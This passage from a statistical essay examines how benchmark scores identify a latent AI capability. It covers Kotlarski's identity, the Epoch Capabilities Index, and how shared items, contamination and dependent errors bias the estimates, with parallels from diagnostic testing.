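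If we have recovered the trait's distribution, we can use it to improve the estimate for one model. When the trait and errors are normal and the trait's variance is 1, the best estimate is the model's mean score, measured from the population average, divided by 1 + s²/K. With one score, the divisor is 1.5, so a score of +2 becomes the +1.33 we saw earlier. With 16 scores, the divisor is only 1.03. The correction matters most for a model at the top of a ranking based on a few scores, because that model is probably there partly by luck.

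### Exact values from two scores

Hu reached a much stronger conclusion in 2022, giving two conditions under which two scores identify the trait exactly for each member of a population. The first is that the population is finite and no two members have the same combination of observed scores, so each combination belongs to one member and therefore to one trait value. Hu calls this the property of leaves, after the saying that no two leaves are alike. The second is that the joint distribution of the scores determines the joint distribution of the scores and the trait, which Kotlarski's identity can establish.

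In one of Hu's examples, the trait is 0 or 1, the first score's error is −1 or 0, and the second score's error is −1.5, 0.5 or 1. The population has twelve members, one for each combination. A first score of 0 can come from a trait of 0 with no error, or from a trait of 1 with an error of −1. There are six such members:

| Trait | Second scores of members whose first score is 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5, 0.5, 1 |
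| 1 | −0.5, 1.5, 2 |

Once we know which errors are possible and how common they are, we can sort the six members into these two rows. A member with a second score of 1 has the lower trait value, and one with a second score of −0.5 has the higher. The method therefore works out the exact error in each score rather than averaging the errors away.

Models on a leaderboard would easily have distinct combinations of scores, but the assumption of independent errors is much harder to meet in a finite population. The first benchmark's error can be independent of the trait and the second error only if each of its values occurs with every combination of the two. With 50 trait values and ten possible errors on each benchmark, that could take 5,000 models. Real leaderboards have a few hundred, and most of those models have errors that no other model shares. Hu describes the result as one about populations,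 not samples, and notes that the argument fails for a continuum of members. The result doesn't give evaluators a way to avoid collecting many scores.

### Long tests can tolerate some dependence

Stout and Junker recover the individual's value by imagining an endless sequence of similar items, which also lets them relax conditional independence. A test has essential independence if, among test takers with the same θ, the variance of the average item score shrinks to zero as the test grows, and the same holds for every weighted average whose weights stay within fixed limits.

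Suppose a test has J items in groups of m, such as questions about the same passage. Within a group, errors have a correlation of ρ at a given θ, and errors in different groups are independent. Each item's error now has a covariance of ρs² with m − 1 others, so the error variance of the average is

(s² / J) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten questions per passage and ρ = 0.3, the second factor is 3.7, and 500 items are only as informative as 135 independent ones. The variance still shrinks to zero as we add passages, so the test is essentially independent. If all the items shared an error, the variance would level off above zero and the test would not be essentially independent.

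Junker uses reading passages to show that this condition is weaker than conditional independence. Two questions on the same passage are still correlated when θ is held fixed. Suppose holding some other single trait fixed removed the dependence between them, and the average score rose steadily with that trait. By Stout's theorem, that trait would be an increasing transformation of θ, so holding it fixed would also hold θ fixed, and the questions would still be correlated. So no such trait exists, although the average score still converges to a value from which θ can be recovered.

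Junker also reports that, under essential independence and some smoothness conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ converges to the right value even if an analyst wrongly treats all the items as independent. The standard error, however, would be wrong. In the example with ten questions per passage, the true standard error of the average score is √3.7 ≈ 1.9 times what the independence formula gives.

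Junker (1993), in *Conditional Association, Essential Independence and Monotone Unidimensional Item Response Models*, calls a one-trait explanation useful if the trait varies in the population, the proportion of right answers rises with it, and estimates of it converge to the true value as the test grows. In the 1990 report, the estimates must also converge after we drop any fixed small group of items, because a latent trait shouldn't depend strongly on the particular items used.

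This last requirement excludes the artificial trait whose binary digits are the test results. If we drop benchmark 1, we lose the first digit and can't recover it with certainty from the other results. The requirement also excludes a knack for one benchmark's answer format, if no other benchmark uses that format. Probabilists call a quantity tail-measurable if we can still calculate it after removing any finite number of measures from the start of an infinite sequence, and Ellis and Junker apply this idea to the latent trait.

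Ellis and Junker proved that a useful one-trait explanation exists if and only if the observable scores satisfy conditional association and vanishing conditional dependence. Conditional association is the pattern of nonnegative covariances that Holland and Rosenbaum derived. Vanishing conditional dependence means that the scores in any finite set become independent of one another as we condition on more and more of the remaining scores.

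If errors are independent and normal, with a trait variance of 1 and error variances of 0.5 as before, two scores have a correlation of 0.67. The correlation falls to 0.40 among models with the same result on one further benchmark, to 0.18 among models with the same results on four, and to 0.02 among models with the same results on 57. If the two benchmarks shared mislabelled items that no other benchmark contained, their correlation would level off well above zero as the number of further benchmarks grew.

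These theorems concern infinite sequences, so they can make a practical problem look harmless. An error that affects ten benchmarks has no effect in the limit, but ten out of 59 is too many to ignore. The assumption that new items resemble the old ones is also doubtful for AI, because developers often build a new benchmark to test something the existing ones don't.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

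The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a value for each model directly, and doesn't try to recover the distribution of capability first. Ho and colleagues assume that the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic curve. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The formula resembles those of item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that Land and Bikel used to find mislabelled items, but it treats a whole benchmark as one measure.

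The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table's cells. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty on large estimates.

Two constants remain arbitrary. As in Land and Bikel's statistical model, we can add the same number to every C and every D. We can also divide every C and D by some number and multiply every slope by it. Neither change affects the product α_b(C_m − D_b). Ho and colleagues fixed both constants by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now fixes them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Changing these conventions, like switching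 from Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserves the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

The choice of curve has more effect on the gaps. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² = 0.868 against 0.864). On any one benchmark, the logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, while the straight line makes the first about 1.5 times as large. Large gaps are probably less sensitive to this choice, because they span several benchmarks of different difficulty. For models close together, the relative sizes of the gaps depend on the choice of curve, and the data give little basis for making it.

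### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71 between predicted and actual scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The estimated trend was also fairly stable when they dropped benchmarks at random. Over 100 random selections, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This check applies the requirement that a trait should survive the removal of some measures to a finite set of benchmarks, but a stable trend doesn't guarantee that each model's value is stable.

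The residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, show where a single capability number predicts scores poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. It is also a sign that the scores remain dependent among models with the same estimated capability, since a better-than-expected result on SWE-bench Verified would suggest a worse-than-expected one on GeoBench. A further dimension of capability could explain this dependence.

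Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind overall but three points ahead in software engineering. A buyer who used the overall index to choose between them for programming would have picked the weaker one.

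### The current index and its precision

The index has grown since the 2025 paper, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169. GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that neither met the standard expected of an employee. The index places a model relative to other models, but no value on the scale marks when a model is good enough for a job.

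Epoch AI now rescales scores to their true floor and ceiling before fitting the curves, and the correction can be large. For example, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 57% on those tiers counts as perfect.

In November 2026, Epoch AI also replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Bogaart and colleagues write that this moved the values by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The new method allows each benchmark its own amount of noise, and the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise at 50%, the standard deviation of the score is

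2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

We can use this to see how precisely a single score locates a model. At an expected score of 50%, a logistic curve rises by α_b/4 per index point. Epoch AI gives slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. One more index point therefore raises the expected score by 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. If both scores had a typical error of 10 percentage points, a WeirdML score alone would locate a model to within about 5 index points, and an ARC-AGI score to within about 2. For a model that scores 98%, either error in index points would be 3.6 times as large. To guard against such cases, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model.

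With more scores, the intervals become fairly narrow. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers less than three months of progress.

### What the index assumes about leftover dependence

The index avoids several assumptions of the recovery theorems. Its errors can shrink near the floor and ceiling. The capabilities can have almost any distribution, because the Bayesian method gives every model the same wide, flat prior. The index also assumes nothing about how capability relates to release date or computing power. Items within a benchmark can depend on each other. If fifty questions share a flawed scoring rule, the flaw affects one benchmark score, and that benchmark's noise term can absorb it.

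However, the index assumes conditional independence between benchmarks. The Bayesian method assigns each score its own probability distribution, given the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise. It has no term for an error that two benchmarks share, so it treats each score as separate evidence. The earlier least-squares method also summed the squared errors score by score.

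Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty gives it about twice the weight, even though the answers are the same. Similarly, if two benchmarks had identical errors, the error variance of their average would be s², but the formula s²/K would give s²/2.

The current list includes related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and two groups of FrontierMath tiers. Epoch AI removes one kind of overlap by using only the newer score when a model has results on both versions of a FrontierMath benchmark. The other related benchmarks still count separately, and counting them this way is right only if their errors are independent.

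The way Epoch AI selects scores could also introduce a shared error. When a model has results at several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest score on each benchmark. If four settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 3 percentage points, the highest would be about 3 points too high on average. A model tested at many settings would gain this advantage on every benchmark over a model tested at only one.

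This kind of dependence matters most when comparing models. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. If shared errors made the true uncertainty 1.5 times as large as calculated, and the uncertainty were roughly normal, these probabilities would fall to about 65% and 94%.

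## What shared items do to the recovered trait

When two benchmarks share questions, their errors are not independent. If a model happens to know an obscure fact needed for a shared question, its right answer raises both scores, and combining the scores counts the same luck twice. Methods for recovering a trait attribute everything the scores have in common to the trait, so they treat this luck as capability.

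### How common items make errors correlate

Among models with the same θ, some do better than the group's average on a given item and some do worse, because of their training data, how they read the notation, or chance. A model's quirk on item i, written qᵢ, is its result on that item minus the group's average. We assume that, within the group, quirks on different items are independent and all have the same variance v.

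The error in a benchmark score is then the average of the model's quirks over the benchmark's items. If benchmark 1 has n₁ items, benchmark 2 has n₂, and m items belong to both, the two errors have the covariance

Cov(u₁, u₂) = (1 / n₁n₂) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(qᵢ, qⱼ) = mv / (n₁n₂)

The double sum runs over every pairing of an item from benchmark 1 with an item from benchmark 2. Only the m pairings of an item with itself contribute, and each adds v. Since the errors have variances v/n₁ and v/n₂, their correlation is

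m / √(n₁n₂)

Two 200-item benchmarks with 120 items in common therefore have errors with a correlation of 0.6.

This assumes that both scores use the same answers to the shared items. If testers run the model separately on each benchmark, the scores have only the lasting part of each quirk in common, because chance differs between runs. Suppose half the models in the group answer an item correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The quirk's variance is 0.25, of which 0.4² = 0.16 comes from lasting differences between models and 0.09 from chance. Separate runs would reduce the correlation from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.38.

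### Overlaps between well-known benchmarks

Developers often make a new benchmark by selecting from an old one. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of the GPQA science questions that expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. BIG-Bench Hard consists of the BIG-bench tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. The last column of the table applies the formula above, assuming that quirks carry over in full.

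| Benchmarks | Overlap | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and GPQA Diamond | 198 of GPQA's 448 questions | 0.66 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | about 6,800 questions, from tests of about 14,000 and 12,000 | 0.52 |
| MATH and its hardest level | about 1,300 of 5,000 test problems | 0.51 |
| BIG-bench and BIG-Bench Hard | 23 of just over 200 tasks | 0.34 |
| MATH and MATH-500 | 500 of 5,000 test problems | 0.32 |

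The figure for MMLU-Pro is probably too high, because MMLU-Pro has up to ten answer options per question instead of MMLU's four, and a model that answered an MMLU question correctly by elimination might miss it in the new version. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard treats each task as a single item.

Shared items distort the recovered trait most when the models being compared are similar in capability, because the distortion depends on how large the shared error is relative to the spread of capability. Even highly correlated errors may have little effect if that spread is wide. For GPQA and its Diamond subset, the covariance of the errors is v/448, which is at most 0.00056 because v can't exceed 0.25 for items marked right or wrong. On a leaderboard that covers several years, expected scores might have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, or a variance of 0.0225, and the overlap would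 add at most 2.5% to the covariance that capability produces. Among similar models whose expected scores have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, it would add up to 30%.

### Near-copies and questions about the same passage

Benchmarks can share errors without sharing items. GSM-Symbolic, for instance, takes word problems from GSM8K and changes the names and numbers, so a model that misunderstands the original will often misunderstand the new version too. If the quirks on two such items have correlation r, the pair adds rv to the double sum, whereas a shared item would add v.

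Items about a common passage can contribute even more, because each question in one benchmark pairs with every question about the same passage in the other. Suppose two 100-item benchmarks use the same 20 reading passages but ask different questions, five per passage in each. If the quirks on any two questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, each passage adds 5 × 5 × 0.3v = 7.5v to the double sum. The 20 passages add 150v, compared with 100v if the benchmarks shared all 100 items and the quirks were independent across items. The correlation within passages also raises each score's error variance by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the correlation between the two scores' errors is 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68.

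A search for matching words could miss many of these links. Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, studied a 36-item questionnaire about close relationships, answered by 35,278 people. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how similar each pair of items was in structure and meaning, and compared the ratings with the correlations that remained between items after fitting a latent trait. The rank correlation was 0.50 for the model's ratings, but −0.10 and 0.06 for two measures of word overlap. But part of the 0.50 may arise because the questionnaire covers both anxiety and avoidance. If a single trait doesn't capture both, similar items will remain correlated because they measure the same disposition.

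### When two of three benchmarks overlap

To see what overlap does to the three-covariance formula, suppose the trait has variance 1 and each of three benchmarks has a loading of 1 and an error variance of 0.5. Benchmarks 1 and 2 are equally long and have 60% of their items in common, so their errors share a component with variance 0.3. Benchmark 3 has no items in common with either. The covariances are then

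c₁₂ = 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and c₁₃ = c₂₃ = 1

The formula gives a trait variance of c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 1.3 for benchmark 1 and the same value for benchmark 2. For benchmark 3, it gives c₁₃c₂₃ / c₁₂ = 1 / 1.3 = 0.77.

| Benchmark | Actual variance from the trait | Formula's variance from the trait | Formula's error variance | Formula's share from the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 87% |
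| 2 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 87% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 51% |

The true share is 67% for all three benchmarks, but the overlapping pair looks the most trustworthy and the clean benchmark looks mediocre. The clean benchmark's estimate falls because the inflated covariance c₁₂ is in its denominator. If benchmarks 1 and 2 had exactly the same items and used the same answers, the shared variance would be 0.5, and the formula would estimate zero error for both.

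Nothing in the results warns us about the mistake, because the error variances are positive and the fit is perfect.

The mistake also affects the estimates for individual models. If we weight the benchmarks by their apparent quality, as we did earlier for benchmarks with different error variances, most of the weight goes to the overlapping pair:

| Weighting | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Actual error variance |
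|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the formula's results | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.23 |
| Best possible | 28% | 28% | 44% | 0.22 |

The formula's results imply an error variance of only 0.09 for the first weighting. A plain average would be simpler and more accurate here.

Suppose we know that benchmarks 1 and 2 overlap but not how large their shared component is. There are now seven unknowns and only six observed numbers. Shared variances of 0 and 0.63 both fit the data. Capability could account for 44% to 87% of the variance of benchmark 1 and 51% to 100% of the variance of benchmark 3. These ranges include the true value of 67%, whereas the formula's precise answers were wrong for all three benchmarks.

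### When all three benchmarks share the component

If benchmark 3 contains the common items too, all three covariances are 1.3. The formula gives every benchmark a trait variance of 1.3 × 1.3 / 1.3 = 1.3 and an error variance of 0.2. The benchmarks now correctly appear equally good, but all of them look better than they are.

This case is worse than the previous one, because adding more benchmarks with the same component doesn't help. Every covariance would still be 1.3, as in a population where the trait has a variance of 1.3 and the errors are independent. We couldn't tell the two explanations apart from benchmark scores, however many models we tested.

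The estimates for individual AI models will be too extreme. Suppose an AI model's three scores average 2 points above the population mean, and the trait and errors are normal. According to the fitted statistical model, the average of the errors has a variance of 0.2 / 3 = 0.067, so the best guess of the AI model's trait is 2 × 1.3 / 1.367 = 1.90. But averaging does not remove the shared component, so the best guess of the AI model's capability is actually 2 × 1 / 1.367 = 1.46.

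### What Kotlarski's identity returns

Kotlarski's identity recovers the whole distribution of the trait from two scores with known loadings. If the scores share a component w, we can write them as

X₁ = θ + w + e₁ and X₂ = θ + w + e₂

where all four hidden quantities are independent and e₁ and w have mean zero. The error of the first score is u₁ = w + e₁. The proof of the identity needed the average of u₁ exp(isX₂) to be zero, but X₂ now contains w as well, so

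E[u₁ exp(isX₂)] = E[w exp(isw)] × E[exp(isθ)] × E[exp(ise₂)]

The first factor is generally not zero. Let φ_w be the characteristic function of w. After we divide by E[exp(isX₂)] and multiply by i, this extra term becomes φ_w′(s)/φ_w(s), so the integral gives log φ(t) + log φ_w(t). Exponentiating gives

φ(t) × φ_w(t)

which is the characteristic function of θ + w. The identity still removes e₁ and e₂ correctly, but it returns the distribution of capability plus the shared component.

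In the earlier example, half the models have a trait value of −1 and half have +1. If w is normal with variance 0.3, the recovered distribution has two humps centred on those values instead of two points. About 9% of models would appear to have capability above 1.5, although none do. A regulator who wanted to know how many models exceed a dangerous level could get a misleading answer even if the average capability were right.

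Unlike the three-covariance formula, the identity uses only two scores, so we can choose a pair of benchmarks with no common items. In the example where only benchmarks 1 and 2 overlap, applying the identity to benchmarks 1 and 3 gives the right distribution. However, we must know the loadings to use it, and we can't get correct loadings from three scores when two of them overlap.

### Distorted pass rates in the eigenvalue method

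In the earlier example of strong and weak models, the eigenvalue method recovered the pass rates on three benchmarks exactly. Now suppose that shared items make results on benchmarks 1 and 2 correlate at 0.38 within each class, which corresponds to a covariance of 0.07. The shares of models that passed both, only benchmark 1, only benchmark 2, and neither become 0.38, 0.17, 0.07 and 0.38. Repeating the calculation gives these pass rates:

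| Benchmark | Strong: actual | Strong: recovered | Weak: actual | Weak: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The recovered gap between the two classes should be 50 percentage points on every benchmark, but it is 73 points on the overlapping benchmarks and 34 on the clean one. The recovered class shares happen to be correct, all the recovered pass rates are possible, and the shares and pass rates together reproduce the data exactly.

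The distortion has the same direction as in the three-covariance formula because both methods use the same ratio. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, solved the two-class case directly. If p₁ is the overall pass rate on benchmark 1 and π is the share of strong models, the pass rates are

strong: p₁ + √(C₁(1 − π)/π)

weak: p₁ − √(C₁π/(1 − π))

where C₁ = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃. A benchmark unrelated to the classes would have C₁ = 0 and a pass rate of p₁ in both. Overlap between benchmarks 1 and 2 raises c₁₂, which pushes the two pass rates apart on those benchmarks and pulls them together on benchmark 3.

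Hu and Schennach's theorem for a continuous trait can also identify the wrong quantity. If every score depends on capability and a shared component only through their sum, the scores are independent given that sum. The theorem's conditions can then hold for the sum instead of capability.

A statistical model that allows for the overlap may still not identify the trait. In a 2014 paper, Allman and colleagues counted the explanations that fit data from small sets of pass/fail measures with two hidden classes. With three measures, any direct dependence between them leaves infinitely many explanations. With four measures and one dependent pair, the pass rates are again identified for almost all values, up to the names of the classes. But if the four measures form two separate dependent pairs, each pair acts as a single measure with four possible values, and two independent measures are too few.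 Infinitely many explanations then fit the data, even though the statistical model has only 13 unknowns for 15 observable probabilities. An evaluator with four columns of scores, from GPQA, GPQA Diamond, MATH and MATH-500, could be in this position.

### A floor on precision

Averaging more scores shrinks only the part of the error that they don't share. Suppose ten benchmarks all contain the same common items, so that each error has a variance of 0.5 and each pair of errors has a covariance of 0.3. The mean of the ten scores has an error variance of

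(10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.3) / 10² = 0.32

because there are ten variances and 90 covariances in the sum. We can also write this as 0.3 + 0.2/10, which makes the floor visible.

| Number of scores | Error variance if errors are independent | Error variance with the shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.302 |

Ten of these scores give about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are still equivalent to fewer than 1.7. If we have ten scores with normally distributed errors and wrongly treat the errors as independent, a 95% interval for a model's capability will contain the true value only 56% of the time. We would also expect the better of two models half a unit apart to have the higher mean 94% of the time, when it actually does so 73% of the time.

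Estimating the error variance from the scores makes the problem worse. When all the benchmarks share the component, the three-covariance formula gives an error variance of 0.2 per benchmark. An analyst would then report an error variance of 0.02 for the mean of ten scores, which is one-sixteenth of the true value.

Counting items shows where the floor comes from. If ten benchmarks have 200 items each, and the same 120 items appear in all ten, there are 920 distinct items. The plain average gives each common item ten times the weight of an item that appears in only one benchmark. If all 920 items counted equally, the error variance would be 0.11.

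The floor depends on how many benchmarks share the component. If only two of the ten benchmarks overlapped, the error variance of the mean would be (10 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3) / 10² = 0.056, only slightly above the 0.05 for independent errors. A single overlap may therefore hardly matter in an average of ten benchmarks, even if it badly distorts an analysis of three.

### The same problem in medical testing

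Medical researchers often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no certain way to tell who has it. Many use the same two-class statistical model, with sick and healthy people in place of strong and weak AI models. They want to know each test's sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. The tests' errors can be dependent because severe cases are easier for every test to detect, or because two tests look for the same substance.

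In a few studies, the researchers could check their estimates against the truth. Pepe and Janes used three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose hearing impairment was also known from a reference measurement. They first ignored the reference and estimated the tests' accuracy by assuming conditional independence:

| Test | Sensitivity: estimated | Sensitivity: actual | False positives: estimated | False positives: actual |
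|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| 2 | 76% | 63% | 13% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |

The tests were positively dependent among both impaired and unimpaired subjects, so all three looked more accurate than they were. The estimated probabilities for individual subjects were also too extreme. When all three tests were positive, the statistical model gave a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of those subjects were impaired. When all three were negative, it gave a probability below 1%, but 23% of those subjects were impaired.

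Near-copied items resemble survey questions that ask the same thing in different words. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about poor grades in three different wordings, in a study discussed in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008). Assuming independence, they estimated that the questions missed 2.1%, 45.1% and 1.2% of the people who had received a D or F. According to university records, the figures were 26.2%, 59.0% and 25.0%. Graduates who had forgotten or wanted to hide a bad grade would probably deny it whatever the wording, so the three answers measured whether people would report a bad grade more than whether they had received one.

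Spencer gives conditions, based on a 1988 result by Uebersax, under which the error rates from such a statistical model can't exceed the true ones. Positive answers must be at least as likely in the positive hidden class as in the negative one, and someone's true status must give no information about their answers beyond what their hidden class gives. Each true group is then a mixture of the two hidden classes, so the true groups' answers can't differ more than the hidden classes' answers do.

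When only some of the tests are dependent, the others can look worse than they are, as the clean benchmark did in the example. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, the first two of which were dependent among sick people, under 504 combinations of sample size, accuracy, prevalence and dependence. Assuming independence typically made the dependent tests look too sensitive, with a median bias of 9 percentage points, and made the independent tests look less specific than they were.

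### Statistical models that fit equally well

Trying several dependence structures and keeping the one that fits best can fail. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that the wrong structure can bias the estimates, and that with few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish one structure from another.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, provide an example with real patients. They reanalysed data on 320 adults with fever in Thailand, who had each taken five tests for the bacterial disease melioidosis. One was a culture, which tries to grow the bacterium from a sample, and the other four were blood tests for antibodies. The statistical model that assumed independence appeared to fit worst. The three that allowed dependence among all four blood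 tests had similar predictive performance, with a slight advantage for the most general one, but they gave different accuracies:

| Blood tests depend on each other among | Sensitivity of culture (95% interval) | Specificity of the IHA blood test (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| infected people only | 60% (52–69) | 84% (75–92) |
| uninfected people only | 74% (59–97) | 75% (61–88) |
| both groups | 67% (57–79) | 76% (66–84) |

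The intervals overlap, so some of the variation may be due to the small sample. But each row's interval leaves out the uncertainty about which row is right. For culture, the upper limit is 69% in the first row and 97% in the second.

The choice of structure doesn't always change the estimates this much. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, fitted three structures to data on the parasitic disease schistosomiasis from Ghana and Uganda and got similar estimates from all of them. For Ghana, all three put prevalence at 15% or 16%. However, their simulations showed that structures can agree and still be wrong, especially when a disease is rare and the fit is poor. In one scenario with a true prevalence of 8%, even a structure that matched how the data were generated gave estimates as high as 37.5%.

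*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated a third variable that affected two tests and found that ignoring the resulting dependence generally caused little bias, even when the variable had a moderate effect. This makes sense if the sick and healthy groups have very different pass rates. A variable that moves pass rates on both tests by 10 percentage points either way adds a covariance of 0.1² = 0.01, compared with 0.0625 from two equally large groups whose pass rates differ by 50 points. But 0.01 is four times the covariance that capability produces among AI models whose expected scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The result therefore applies better to a leaderboard with a wide range of models than to a comparison of the best ones.

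In simulations reported in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), including the correct pairs of dependent tests in the model gave substantially better estimates than assuming independence. The published version of Pepe and Janes's *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence partly from biological knowledge of how the tests work. For benchmarks, the equivalent is knowledge of where the items came from. Evaluators have an advantage because they can compare the item lists of public benchmarks and count the overlap.

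## Contamination, training data, prompts and model families as common causes

Two benchmarks with no questions in common can still be dependent, because the models' training data or the software that marks their answers, for example, may affect both scores. As with shared items, this matters only if it happens among models with the same capability θ.

Let f be a nuisance factor. Suppose that among models with the same θ, each extra unit of f raises the first score by a₁ points and the second by a₂ points, and nothing else links the two scores. Then

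Cov(x₁, x₂ | θ) = a₁a₂ Var(f | θ)

The covariance is zero if f affects only one of the scores or doesn't vary among equally capable models. For example, badly worded instructions create no dependence if they lower the scores of equally capable models by the same number of points.

### Contamination of one benchmark, and of two together

In the earlier example of two classes and three pass/fail benchmarks, strong models passed benchmark 1 with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.3. Now suppose that 40% of the models in each class saw benchmark 1 during training, and that these models pass it with probability 0.95 whichever class they belong to. The pass rates become

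strong: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.86

weak: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.56

If having seen benchmark 1 doesn't affect results on benchmarks 2 and 3 within a class, the three results are still independent given the class. The eigenvalue method then exactly recovers benchmark 1's pass rates of 0.86 and 0.56, along with the correct class shares and pass rates on the other two benchmarks. Contamination changes only benchmark 1's measurement channel, and the theorems for three scores allow channels of almost any shape. This holds even if contamination is more common among strong models than among weak ones.

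Contamination does make benchmark 1 a worse test, though. A model that passes it is now strong with probability 61%, down from 73%. If every model had seen the benchmark and passed it, the two classes would have the same pass rate and the method would fail. Analysts should also avoid using a contaminated benchmark to fix the trait's scale. Contamination is a bigger problem for Kotlarski's identity than for the eigenvalue method. It usually helps weak models more, because strong models have less room to improve, so the average error varies with θ, which neither version of the identity allows.

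Identification fails when models contaminated on one benchmark are more likely than other equally capable models to be contaminated on another. Suppose that among models with the same θ, 30% are contaminated on benchmark 1 and 30% on benchmark 2, and contamination adds 10 points to a model's score on each affected benchmark. The covariance between the two scores from contamination is then 10 × 10 × (P − 0.3 × 0.3), where P is the share of these models contaminated on both. The table compares this with the covariance that capability produces when expected scores on both benchmarks have a standard deviation of 5 or 15 points.

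| Contaminated on both | Covariance given θ | Relative to capability, similar models (5 points) | Relative to capability, wide range (15 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 11 | 44% | 5% |
| 30% | 21 | 84% | 9% |

Each benchmark's contamination rate is the same in all three rows, but in the first row the benchmarks are contaminated independently. The other two rows are probably more realistic, because two benchmarks posted on public websites can enter a training set through the same web crawl, and a developer who carefully filters out one set of test questions will probably filter out others too.

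### Measurements of contamination

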